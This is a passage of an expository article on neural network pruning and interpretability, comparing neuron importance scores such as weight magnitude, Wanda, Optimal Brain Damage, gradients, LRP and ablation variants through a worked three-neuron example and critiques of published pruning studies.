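# Pruning as a test of which neurons matter, and whether neuron-level findings hold in compressed models

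## Neurons, importance and pruning

Pruning permanently removes parts of a trained neural network to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained network do. Both fields rank neurons by how much the network seems to depend on them. Engineers want to know which neurons they can remove, while an interpretability researcher may want to know whether the network actually uses a neuron that responds to pictures of cats. Pruning can test claims about parts of a network, because experimenters can check whether the network still works without them. How much such a test can show depends on how the parts were removed and what happened to the rest of the network afterwards.

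### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. Many networks use a function that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input. In symbols, neuron *i* computes *x_i = f(Σ_j w_ij x_j)*, where *x_j* are the incoming activations, *w_ij* the weights and *f* the fixed function. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same while the network is in use, but the activations change with every input.

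If a neuron's two inputs are 2 and 1, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.3, their weighted sum is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the activation is also 0.7.

Real networks repeat this on a large scale. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, has 8 layers and 60 million parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) cite that count in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* to explain why such systems are hard to understand even when every number is visible. In a convolutional network such as AlexNet, a neuron means a channel, which is a single set of weights applied at every position in the image. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the neurons are in each layer's feed-forward block, which typically expands the model's internal vector to about four times its width and then shrinks it back.

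### Weight pruning, structured pruning and quantization

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights it has set to zero. If an engineer prunes the smaller weight of the example neuron, the −0.3, the neuron remains and its activation on the same input rises from 0.7 to 1.0. In general, pruning changes a layer's weight matrix by some amount Δ*W*, so the layer's output on an input *x* shifts by Δ*W x* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*). The same deletions therefore change the output a lot on some inputs and hardly at all on others, and any shift carries into later layers.

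Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, or other whole units such as attention heads. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) describes how this works in a language model where two matrices carry numbers into the feed-forward neurons and one carries them out. Deleting a neuron removes one row from each of the first two matrices and one column from the third. The smaller matrices run faster on ordinary hardware without special treatment. Developers use structured pruning on models they release. For *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), they cut the neurons in each feed-forward layer from 20,480 to 15,680, nearly a quarter, and also removed whole layers, which reduced the model from 12 billion parameters to 9 billion. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) comes from a model that splits its feed-forward blocks into many small "experts" and uses only a few at a time. Its developers ranked the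 neurons inside each expert by their contribution to the expert's output and trimmed all the experts in a layer to the same size.

Structured pruning removes whole neurons, while weight pruning removes individual connections and leaves every neuron in place. Frankle and Bau (2019) note in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* that their pruned image models had fewer parameters but the same number of neurons as before. Counting surviving neurons is therefore pointless after weight pruning. A neuron that has lost all its outgoing connections is still in the matrix but contributes nothing, and one that has lost half its incoming connections may respond to something new. A neuron that survives structured pruning may also behave differently, because even if its own weights are intact, some of the neurons that fed it may be gone.

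Quantization stores weights at lower precision rather than removing them, so slightly different values can end up the same. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) used the simplest version, which rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. The step is the largest weight in a group divided by the largest whole number the format can hold. With four bits, the whole numbers run from −8 to 7. For the example neuron, the step is 0.5 / 7, or about 0.071, so the weight −0.3 rounds to −4 steps, or about −0.286. The activation moves from 0.7 to 0.714. This change is tiny, but quantization makes such changes throughout the network at once.

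### Where the link came from

Around 1990, pruning researchers were ranking the parts of networks by their estimated effect on error. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it. They removed the least relevant unit, retrained, and repeated. They wanted to improve performance on new data and to understand networks whose insides looked to them like "a big pile of goo". For understanding, they wrote, one may prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is right in all of them.

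Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, applied much the same idea to single weights. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error would have taken far too long, so they estimated the effect from the curvature of the error function. They wanted a smaller network for reading handwritten digits, and they found from the estimates that several large groups of parameters were expendable. They removed the second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters, and the error rate on test digits fell. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which presents a successor method named Optimal Brain Surgeon, warns against simply deleting the smallest weights, because small weights can be necessary for low error.

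Ablation means silencing a component to see what changes. Interpretability researchers took the idea from neuroscientists, who have long studied brains by looking at the effects of damage. Silencing one chosen neuron is very hard in a living brain, but anyone with the weights of an artificial network can do it exactly. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) describes experiments on image classifiers in which "cat neurons", active only for pictures of cats, were no more important than neurons with no obvious preference. Since a neuron's selectivity did not predict its importance, Barrett and colleagues asked what does, and turned to the pruning literature, where engineers had been working on the question for almost thirty years.

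### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An importance score ranks neurons or weights by how much the model is thought to depend on them. To test whether a score finds parts the network can do without, an experimenter removes the lowest-scoring parts and compares the damage with that from some other choice. Le Cun and colleagues found that deleting the weights with the smallest estimated effect first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion did so badly that its curve would not fit on the same graph. The random comparison matters because many networks can lose many parts with little damage, so even a poor score can look good. A score that passes is useful for compression, but the test does not show what any neuron computes.

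Pruning can remove a neuron that has a clear role, as a small example from Mozer and Smolensky shows. Their network had four on-off inputs, A to D, and had to switch its output on when A and B were both on, with one exception: the output also had to be on when all four inputs were off. When the network was trained with two hidden units, one learned the rule and the other learned the exception. Their estimate of relevance averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Pruning would therefore remove the exception unit, and the remaining network would still get 15 of the 16 possible inputs right.

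The low-ranking unit had a precise job that is easy to describe, and it scored low because that job rarely came up. Finding the job requires looking at which inputs activate the unit, since the score of 0.17 alone doesn't reveal it. Conversely, people could name what a cat neuron responded to but could not tell from the name how much worse the network would perform without it. The ranking also depends on which error measure the experimenter chooses. When Mozer and Smolensky computed relevance from squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher than the rule unit (0.033 against 0.029), because the network learned the exception last and most of the remaining error was on the exception.

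A neuron that responds to dogs in the original model may not do so after pruning, even if the network loses no accuracy. Frankle and Bau tested this in image models by checking, before and after pruning, which neurons matched concepts that people can name. They retrained the pruned networks from a point early in training, which gave neurons ample opportunity to take on new roles.

The main practical question is whether findings about a model still hold after it is compressed, because the compressed version is the one people use. Gupte and colleagues note that developers often compress a language model after researchers have finished analysing the original, and Duan makes the same observation about safety audits and about interventions that steer a model's behaviour. When Apple introduced its third generation of foundation models in June 2026, it said that it had compressed them substantially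 by quantization-aware training, a method in which the weights adapt to low precision during training. The pruned Nemotron Nano 2 differs from its original in more than the parts removed. To make the reasoning version, the developers trained the shrinking network to imitate the original on roughly 136 billion tokens (pieces of text), and then tuned it in several further rounds. An analysis of the 12-billion-parameter original might carry over to the 9-billion-parameter product, but this needs to be checked.

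The usual acceptance tests for compression measure accuracy on set tasks or perplexity (how badly a language model predicts text), but do not check whether neuron-level findings still hold. Duan found a quantized model with better perplexity than the original, even though some of its internal features, as identified by a sparse autoencoder, no longer closely matched their original activity. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) is more encouraging, and reports that autoencoders trained on two original models stayed largely usable on pruned versions. The two results concern different kinds of compression and different measures, so they need not conflict.

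### Three meanings of "matters"

People who disagree about whether a neuron matters have sometimes measured different things.

Ablation without retraining measures how much a network needs a neuron when the rest of the network stays fixed. Setting a neuron's activation to zero has the same immediate effect on the output as deleting the neuron, since every product it sends to the next layer becomes zero, but the experimenter can undo it. The effects of removing single parts do not simply add up, however. Le Cun and colleagues predicted the damage from deleting many weights by summing the estimates for each one. The prediction held for about 800 deletions, some 30% of the network, but beyond that the real error rose faster than the sum. Redundancy is one possible cause, since a network in which two neurons do the same job can spare either of them but not both.

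A trained network may need a part that it could do without after retraining, so being needed even after retraining is a stronger condition. To test for it, the experimenter removes the part, retrains the remaining weights, and measures performance again. *Optimal Brain Damage* reports error curves with and without retraining. Error was higher without retraining. With retraining, it stayed almost level until about 1,500 parameters, 60% of the total, had been deleted. The deleted weights may well have been doing something in the trained network, but the retraining results show that the remaining weights could take over. Retraining is not always necessary, though. Mozer and Smolensky were surprised to find that removing a hidden unit often left performance above their threshold without further training.

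Finally, a neuron or group of neurons can be sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour continues with nothing else to support it. To test this, the experimenter keeps the group and silences the rest. The opposite test, deleting the group and watching for damage, can make a sufficient group look unimportant, because other neurons may support the behaviour without it.

Mozer and Smolensky's best-known example, about toy trains, depends on this difference. The network had to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones using seven features. Either of two pairs of features is enough to determine the direction: a long car with a triangular load, or an open car with white wheels. The trained network used nearly all its inputs rather than relying on either pair, because six of the seven features correlated with direction to some degree. Mozer and Smolensky then pruned it to two inputs,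 retraining after each cut, and all 100 runs ended with one of the two sufficient pairs. Picking two inputs at random would succeed 9.5% of the time (2 of the 21 possible pairs). The result is excellent as a test of the relevance score but much weaker as evidence about the original network, because the surviving pair was enough for the task only after the network had retrained around it, and in other runs the other pair survived.

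## Choosing an importance score

Mozer and Smolensky defined a neuron's relevance as the difference in the network's error with and without that neuron. This is the most direct measure of how much the network depends on the neuron, but it requires a separate run of the network for every neuron. Most other importance scores are substitutes that take less computation, and they can rank neurons differently even in a network small enough to work out by hand.

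### An example with three neurons

Suppose a network's output is *y = 2h_1 + h_2 + 0.5h_3*, where *h_1*, *h_2* and *h_3* are the activations of three neurons. Most scores depend on a sample of inputs, called the calibration data, which here has two inputs, A and B. Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 on both. Neuron 2 has an activation of 2 on A and 0 on B, and neuron 3 has an activation of 0 on A and 3 on B. The output is therefore 4 on A and 3.5 on B. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is half the squared difference between output and target, averaged over the two inputs. The targets equal the current outputs, so the loss starts at zero.

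Direct ablation gives neuron *i* the score *I_i = L(neuron i silenced) − L(intact)*, where *L* is the average loss on the calibration data. Setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the output by 2 on both inputs, so its score is ½ × 2² = 2. Setting neuron 2 to zero lowers the output by 2 on input A only, so its score, averaged over both inputs, is 1. Neuron 3 contributes 1.5 on input B only, so its score is 0.5625.

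This score assumes very little about the network, but it needs an extra run over the calibration data for each neuron. In *C-SWAP*, Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025) cut the outgoing connections of one neuron at a time and timed the procedure on a single graphics processor. It took about two minutes for the 2,880 neurons of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and nearly 35 hours for the 46,080 neurons of a vision transformer.

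### Scores from weights and activations

Weight magnitude is the easiest score to compute. It needs no data and takes almost no time. For a single weight it is |*w*|, and for a neuron it is usually the length of its weight vector, √(Σ*w*²). In the example, the outgoing weights are 2, 1 and 0.5, which ranks the neurons in the same order as zero ablation. The assumption is that small weights make small contributions. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) notes that pruning channels this way relies on channels with smaller weights always producing weaker activations.

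That assumption can fail because rescaling a neuron's weights can change its score without changing the network's outputs. If each neuron turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, then dividing neuron 3's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplying its outgoing weight by ten would leave the outputs exactly the same. But the outgoing weight would now be 5, which would move neuron 3 from last place to first.

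Some scores use the weights in more elaborate ways. Chowdhury, Katlariwala and Kashyap (2025), in *Effective Fine-Tuning with Eigenvector Centrality Based Pruning*, link neurons in a layer whose weight vectors point in similar directions, then score each neuron by its centrality in the resulting graph. Centrality is high for neurons linked to other central neurons. The scores *c* solve *Ac = λc*, where *A* holds the similarities above a threshold and *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of *A*. The method removes the least central neurons, which is debatable because a neuron that resembles many others might be the easiest to replace. On a flower-classification dataset, the pruned and fine-tuned network reached 48% accuracy, against 30% for a baseline VGGNet. This result supports the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't separate the effect of the centrality ranking from the effect of having a smaller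 layer.

Mean activation is the average of *h_i* over the calibration data, and computing it requires only forward passes. It is a good measure of importance only if the neurons that fire most matter most. In the example, the averages are 1, 1 and 1.5, so neuron 3 ranks first, but it ranks last under zero ablation. Mean activation doesn't account for what the next layer does with the activation, and here the next layer multiplies neuron 3's activation by only 0.5. It also has the same scaling problem as weight magnitude. After the rescaling above, neuron 3's average would be 0.15 and it would rank last.

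Wanda, a popular method for pruning language models, combines the two kinds of information. It scores the weight from input *j* into neuron *i* as *S_ij = |w_ij| · ‖x_j‖*, where *‖x_j‖* is the square root of the summed squares of that input's values over the calibration data. Rescaling no longer affects the score, because any factor that shrinks the activation enlarges the weight by the same amount. The three outgoing weights score 2.83, 2 and 1.5. Squaring these scores and dividing by four gives exactly the zero-ablation costs.

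The match is exact because the example has a single linear output and a squared loss. In a deep network, Wanda estimates how much deleting a weight would change the output of that weight's layer. Later layers may amplify or suppress this change, and the score doesn't account for that. However, Wanda takes little compute because it needs forward passes but no derivatives.

### Scores from derivatives

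Le Cun and colleagues derived the curvature estimate in *Optimal Brain Damage* from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slopes and curvatures there. If each weight *w_i* changes by *δw_i*, the loss changes by

*δL = Σ_i g_i δw_i + ½ Σ_i H_ii δw_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} H_ij δw_i δw_j + higher-order terms*

Here *g_i* is the slope of the loss with respect to weight *i*, and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Le Cun and colleagues kept only the middle sum with the *H_ii*. They dropped the slopes on the grounds that training had reached a minimum, where slopes are zero. Dropping the *H_ij* terms assumes that the damage from deleting several weights is the sum of the separate damages, and dropping the higher-order terms assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic over the distance the weight moves. Deleting a weight means *δw_i = −w_i*, so the score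 is

*s_i = ½ H_ii w_i²*

In the example, *H_ii* for an outgoing weight is the average squared activation, which is 1, 2 and 4.5 for the three neurons. The scores are 2, 1 and 0.5625, the same as in zero ablation, because the loss is quadratic. The assumptions are less likely to hold in real networks. For instance, language model training usually stops well before a minimum, so the slopes may not be zero.

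Computing only the diagonal of the Hessian takes about as much work as computing a gradient, but the full matrix for AlexNet's 60 million parameters would have 3.6 quadrillion entries. Optimal Brain Surgeon, which keeps the interactions between weights, requires the inverse of the full matrix, so using it on large networks requires further approximation.

Gradient times activation keeps the slopes and drops the curvature. It scores neuron *i* as

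*G_i = h_i · ∂F/∂h_i*

where *F* is whatever quantity the experimenter cares about. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, use the probability of the target answer as *F*. The score then estimates how far that probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses to find gradients, scores every neuron at once.

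In the example, this score is zero for all three neurons if *F* is the loss, because the targets equal the outputs, which puts the loss at its minimum and makes every slope zero. The neurons do contribute to the output, but a very small change to any of them has no first-order effect on the loss. If *F* is the output *y* instead, the average scores are 2, 1 and 0.75, which gives the same ranking as zero ablation.

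A milder form of the same problem affects probabilities. When a model assigns probability *p* to an answer, the slope of *p* with respect to the answer's raw score is *p(1 − p)*, which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. The examples on which the model is most confident can therefore count for very little in the average. In a language model, the ranking also depends on which tokens the experimenter scores.

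Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by adding up slopes along a path instead of taking one slope at the end. The path runs from a reference activation *h′* to the actual activation *h*:

*IG_i = (h_i − h′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_i (h′ + α(h − h′)) dα*

If only one neuron moves along the path, the integral equals the difference in *F* between the two ends, which is the ablation effect with its sign reversed. If all the neurons move together, the method divides the total change among them. With zero as the reference and the loss as *F*, the three neurons in the example get 3.75, 2 and 1.3125 (ignoring the sign), which add up to 7.0625, the loss with all three silenced. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over several points, each with its own forward and backward pass. Onami and colleagues chose gradient times activation because this sum took too much computation for every neuron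 in language models with 4 to 20 billion parameters.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Researchers developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain individual decisions of a classifier, for instance by highlighting the parts of a picture that supported the answer "cat". The method starts with an amount of "relevance" at the output and passes it backwards. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. The version that Yeom and colleagues use for pruning is

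*R_i = Σ_k R_k · (h_i w_ki)⁺ / Σ_j (h_j w_kj)⁺*

where *k* runs over the neurons of the next layer, *w_ki* is the weight from neuron *i* into neuron *k*, and the plus sign means that negative products count as zero. The amounts a neuron hands back always add up to the amount it received, so no relevance appears or disappears between layers. For pruning, Yeom and colleagues start with exactly 1 at the correct class for every image, so that images the network is unsure about count as much as the others.

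On input A of the example, neurons 1 and 2 each contribute 2 of the total output of 4, so each gets 0.5. On input B, neuron 1 gets 2/3.5 and neuron 3 gets 1.5/3.5. Averaged over the two inputs, the scores are 0.54 for neuron 1, 0.25 for neuron 2 and 0.21 for neuron 3.

Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass per image, about the same as computing a gradient. However, the rule assigns no relevance to a neuron whose outgoing products are all negative, even if the network cannot rule out a wrong class without it. The scores also depend on how the network is written down. Before applying LRP to ResNets, Yeom and colleagues had to merge the normalisation layers into the neighbouring convolutions, which leaves the predictions the same but changes the relevance.

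| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight magnitude | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | None beyond the weights |
| Mean activation | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Forward passes |
| Wanda | 2.83 | 2 | 1.5 | Forward passes |
| Second-order (Optimal Brain Damage) | 2 | 1 | 0.5625 | Forward and backward passes |
| Gradient times activation, on the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | Forward and backward passes |
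| Gradient times activation, on the output | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | Forward and backward passes |
| Integrated gradients, on the loss | 3.75 | 2 | 1.3125 | Several backward passes per input |
| LRP | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 | Forward and backward passes |
| Zero ablation | 2 | 1 | 0.5625 | One run per neuron |
| Mean ablation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.28125 | One run per neuron, plus the averages |

### Zero ablation or mean ablation

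Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its average over the calibration data. Neuron 1's activation is always 1, so replacing it with its average doesn't change the output or the loss. Neuron 2's average is 1, and substituting it makes the output wrong by 1 on both inputs, which raises the loss by 0.5. Neuron 3's average is 1.5, and substituting it makes the output wrong by 0.75 on both inputs, which raises the loss by 0.28125.

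So neuron 1 is the most important of the three under zero ablation but has no importance under mean ablation. It adds a constant 2 to the output, so if an engineer deletes it, the output is wrong by 2 on every input. But most layers also have a bias, a fixed number added to each total, and the engineer could add 2 to the bias to leave every output unchanged. Both scores are correct, because zero ablation measures the damage from deletion alone and mean ablation measures the damage that remains after the bias is corrected. For an interpretability researcher who wants to know whether a neuron carries information about the input, the mean-ablation score of 0 is more useful, because an activation that never varies carries none.

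The same choice is implicit in some of the scores that take less compute. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. Integrated gradients needs a reference, and if that reference is the mean, the path from it to neuron 1's activation has zero length, so the neuron's score is zero.

Mean ablation has a weakness too, because it can give the next layer a value it has never received. Neuron 2 is always either 2 or 0, but mean ablation sets it to 1. Resample ablation avoids this by substituting the activation from a different input. Swapping the activations of inputs A and B gives the three neurons scores of 0, 2 and 1.125, so neuron 2's score becomes the highest. Optimal ablation instead searches for the constant that does the least damage, which in this example is the mean.

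*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of small groups of components in language models, used zero ablation for its main experiments and repeated them with mean ablation as a check, because zero is an arbitrary value for a model. Zero ablation can be unusually harsh in a transformer, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains. All components read from and write to a shared running total, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can push later components outside the range of values they normally receive. With zero ablation, the smaller model had to keep more components to perform well. How the mean is computed also matters. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples separately for each position in the text, so information that depends only on position survives the ablation.

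How much the replacement value matters varies between models. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, silenced randomly chosen attention neurons in four transformers. The language model Mistral 7B originally predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With half of its attention neurons silenced, accuracy was 48.0% with zero ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation, and 51.3% when each neuron was set to its most common value. Resampling from random or generated text reduced accuracy to between 18% and 27%. In a vision transformer, zero and mean ablation both gave 48.7%.

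The gap between replacing activations with zero and with their mean is probably small in these results because of the neurons Pochinkov and colleagues chose. Most attention neurons have activations centred near zero, so the two methods insert nearly the same number. The study left out feed-forward neurons, whose activation functions are biased towards positive values. A neuron that can never be negative has a mean above zero unless it is always zero, so the gap could well be larger for feed-forward neurons.

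### Pruning with interpretability scores

Several groups have built pruning methods on interpretability scores, often with good results. How strongly those results support a score depends on the baselines the method was compared with.

Yeom and colleagues compared LRP with weight magnitude, a plain gradient score and a first-order Taylor score, which is related to gradient times activation. They trained small networks with 3,000 hidden neurons on simple two-dimensional patterns, then removed 1,000 neurons according to each score. LRP and weight magnitude preserved the networks' decisions well, while the other two did much worse. Weight magnitude did best with only one reference point per class, but LRP was ahead with five or more.

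LRP and magnitude both produced working networks, although their rankings were almost unrelated. Among the first 250 neurons that each would remove, the overlap was 0.2%, 3.3% and 9.8% on the three patterns. Two random choices of 250 from 3,000 would overlap by about 8.3%. Both scores therefore found neurons that the network could spare, but neither identified a unique set of neurons that mattered. These networks were far larger than their task required, which must have made it easier for both scores to succeed.

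On larger image classifiers, Yeom and colleagues removed 5% of the channels at a time and fine-tuned after each cut. With 55% of ResNet-50's channels gone, pruning by LRP left 85.4% accuracy on a dataset of scene photographs, compared with 80.2% for magnitude and 88.3% for the unpruned network. The differences almost disappeared on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, where all four scores left between 93.0% and 93.5% accuracy after 30% of the channels were removed from another classifier, VGG-16. LRP's advantage was much larger without fine-tuning. In a test with three ImageNet classes and ten images per class, it beat magnitude by up to 48.3 points on ResNet-18.

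These results show that LRP is a better pruning criterion than its three competitors in many settings. They are weaker evidence that LRP ranks individual neurons correctly, because the criteria also differed in which layers they pruned. In VGG-16, LRP and magnitude pruned mostly near the output, whereas the gradient and Taylor criteria pruned more from the lower layers. Without an extra normalisation step, the competing criteria sometimes removed so much of one layer that they disconnected the network's input from its output. A random control that removed the same number of channels from each layer would separate the effect of choosing layers from the effect of choosing neurons within them, but the four criteria did not include random pruning.

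*Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) extends this work to vision transformers and tunes the settings of the attribution methods for pruning. It reports higher compression than earlier work while accuracy on ImageNet stayed high. The tuning is sensible engineering, but it weakens the result as a test of an explanation, because if a score is chosen for pruning well, good pruning is no longer independent evidence that the score describes the network correctly. The same group has since applied LRP to language models in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (2025).

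The choice of comparison method is a more serious problem in medical imaging. Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, pruned three kinds of classifier on four datasets, including X-rays and ultrasound images. They ranked neurons by LRP, integrated gradients or DL-Backtrace, a method from their own company. The table below gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points across all models and datasets. The ranges cover three ways of selecting the calibration images, including random selection.

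| Share of neurons removed | LRP | Integrated gradients | DL-Backtrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.1 to 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 30% | 1.6 to 2.7 | 2.6 to 3.9 | 5.4 to 5.9 |
| 50% | 19.6 to 20.5 | 22.4 to 25.5 | 21.5 to 23.9 |
| 70% | 38.2 to 39.7 | 37.5 to 39.8 | 38.4 to 40.0 |

LRP did best at 30% pruning, but the standard deviation across models and datasets was about 4 points for LRP and up to 12 for DL-Backtrace, and by 70% the three methods performed about the same. The comparison included only interpretability scores, so it cannot show that interpretability helped. Perhaps these classifiers could lose almost any 15% of their neurons without harm. Removing neurons at random would have been an easy way to test this.

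Bauvin and colleagues did include random pruning, and it changes the picture. They pruned four image classifiers without any retraining and summarised each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against the share of parameters removed. Their own score is a form of direct ablation:

*ξ_n = (1/M) Σ_x (σ*_n(x) − σ(x)) / σ(x)*

Here *σ(x)* is the probability of the correct class for image *x*, *σₙ(x)* is the same probability after cutting neuron *n*'s outgoing connections, and *M* is the number of images. A negative score means the neuron helps. For each class, a statistical test checks whether the change is significant at the 5% level, and a neuron counts as "critical" if it significantly affects at least one class and its overall score is negative. Because the ten classes are tested separately, a neuron with no effect would appear significant for at least one class 40% of the time if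 the tests were independent. Bauvin and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather keep a useless neuron than lose one that a single class depends on.

C-SWAP works backwards from the output layer and removes non-critical neurons as it goes, so some neurons are already gone when it scores the next ones. A variant called C-BP uses the same causal score but ranks all the neurons once, before removing any.

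| Method | Average area (higher is better) | ResNet-50 only |
|---|---|---|
| Random pruning | 27.4 | 30.8 |
| Weight magnitude | 29.1 | 24.0 |
| C-BP (ranked once) | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 22.4 |
| LRP | 40.3 | 18.2 |
| C-SWAP | 67.5 | 80.3 |

LRP has a good average, but that average covers only three of the networks because the software did not work on MobileNetV2. On ResNet-50, LRP, integrated gradients and magnitude all did worse than random pruning, so they failed as guides to which neurons that network can spare. Bauvin and colleagues suggest that some attribution scores are too specific to individual classes to capture a neuron's overall role in a large network.

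C-BP beat random pruning on all four networks, though on the vision transformer the margin was smaller than the variation between runs. This is moderate evidence that the causal score contains information about importance. Most of C-SWAP's lead over C-BP comes from the pruning procedure, since both use the same score. But removing neurons gradually is not enough on its own. Bauvin and colleagues also adapted a circuit-finding method that prunes step by step with a different measure of damage and a fixed threshold, and it averaged only 33.6.

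Direct ablation is more expensive in large language models, so Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, applied it to attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. They masked each head in turn and measured the average rise in loss on reasoning problems:

*Δ(h) = E[L(model with head h masked) − L(intact model)]*

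They rescaled these values to a factor *I(h)* between 1 and 10, then scored every weight as *S_ij = |w_ij| · I(h)* and set the lowest-scoring weights to zero. They gave each feed-forward weight the average factor of the heads in its layer. Feed-forward weights make up about four-fifths of the weights in the pruned layers of Llama-3-8B, so for most of the model the method does not measure the effect of the weights it removes.

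At 20% sparsity, Llama scored 70.8% on ARC-Challenge (science questions) when pruned with the new method, compared with 43.9% when pruned with Wanda. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems), it scored 65.4% with the new method and 72.1% with Wanda. At 50% sparsity, Llama's perplexity on ordinary text rose to 428 with the new method, compared with 56 with Wanda, but Mistral scored higher with the new method on all three reasoning tests.

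Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. Llama pruned with Wanda scored 59.5% on GSM8K at 10% sparsity and 72.1% at 20%, so removing more weights apparently improved the score by over 12 points. That gain is as large as the new method's 12-point advantage at 10% sparsity. Sheth and colleagues suggest that answer formatting may explain one of the GSM8K results, and formatting could be affecting others too.

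Wanda was also the only competing method. The new score multiplies weight magnitude by a head factor, so it could beat Wanda even if the head factors added nothing to magnitude alone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that including plain magnitude pruning would strengthen the comparison. A more direct control would be to shuffle the factors among the heads and prune again. If accuracy stayed the same, the masking experiments would have contributed nothing to the result.

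## Removing neurons and measuring the damage

One pruning method can outperform another because its importance score is better, because it removes neurons in a better order, or because it happens to spare a fragile layer. In the deletion test, the experimenter isolates the effect of the score by removing all the chosen neurons at once, without retraining, and varying only the score used to choose them.

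### The deletion test

The experimenter scores every neuron, sorts them all into a single ranking, removes the lowest-ranked *k*% and measures the network's error. The experimenter then restores the intact network, removes the highest-ranked *k*% and measures the error again. If the score is good, removing the lowest-ranked neurons raises the error only a little, while removing the highest-ranked raises it a lot. It is best to repeat the test for several values of *k*, because which of two scores does better can depend on how many neurons are removed.

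The validity gap is the difference between the two errors:

*Gap(S, k) = E_top(S, k) − E_bottom(S, k)*

Here *S* is the score and *E* is the error after removing the top or bottom *k*% of its ranking. In the three-neuron example, weight magnitude ranks neuron 1 highest and neuron 3 lowest. Removing neuron 1 raises the loss by 2 and removing neuron 3 raises it by 0.5625, so the gap is about 1.44. After the rescaling that moves neuron 3 to first place and leaves neuron 2 last, the gap becomes 0.5625 − 1, or about −0.44. The negative sign correctly indicates that the ranking is wrong.

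A random control removes the same number of neurons, chosen at random. In the example, removing one neuron at random raises the loss by 1.19 on average, so a score helps only if removing its lowest-ranked neuron raises the loss by less than that. The gap for a random ranking should be close to zero, because the neurons at the two ends of a random list are equally important on average.

A layer-matched control is stricter. If pruning by a score removes 900 neurons from late layers and 100 from early ones, the control removes the same number from each layer but picks them at random. If the control does no more damage than pruning by the score, the score has identified layers that can spare neurons, but there is no evidence that it identifies which neurons within them matter.

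### Seven scores on five language models

Eswar, Seth and colleagues ran this test in *Faithfulness to Refusal* (July 2026) on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared seven scores: random numbers, weight magnitude, mean activation, a version of Wanda, LRP, integrated gradients, and a "consensus" that averages each item's rank under LRP and integrated gradients. They computed the scores on 128 Wikipedia passages, then removed up to 90% of the items in steps of 5% and measured perplexity on 256 other passages.

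The study deletes neuron rows, which are single rows of any weight matrix in a transformer block, by setting their weights and biases to zero. Each feed-forward neuron has two of these rows, one in each of two input matrices, and these matrices contain two-thirds of the 1,376,256 rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The model multiplies the results from the two rows together, so zeroing either row silences the neuron. Deleting 30% of the rows at random therefore silences about 51% of the feed-forward neurons (1 − 0.7²) and also damages the attention layers. A score that gives a neuron's two rows similar ranks will silence fewer neurons for the same number of deleted rows, which gives it some advantage over random deletion even if it is poor at telling important neurons from unimportant ones.

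The table shows results for LLaMA-3.1-8B at 30%. The gap in loss is the difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities. Task accuracy is the average over eight standard tests after removing the lowest-ranked rows.

| Score | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed | Perplexity, highest 30% removed | Gap in loss | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 10.6 | 10.6 | – | 67.1% |
| Consensus | 66 | 1,540,000 | 10.1 | 39.2% |
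| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 9.6 | 38.3% |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 9.2 | 29.2% |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.9 | 29.9% |
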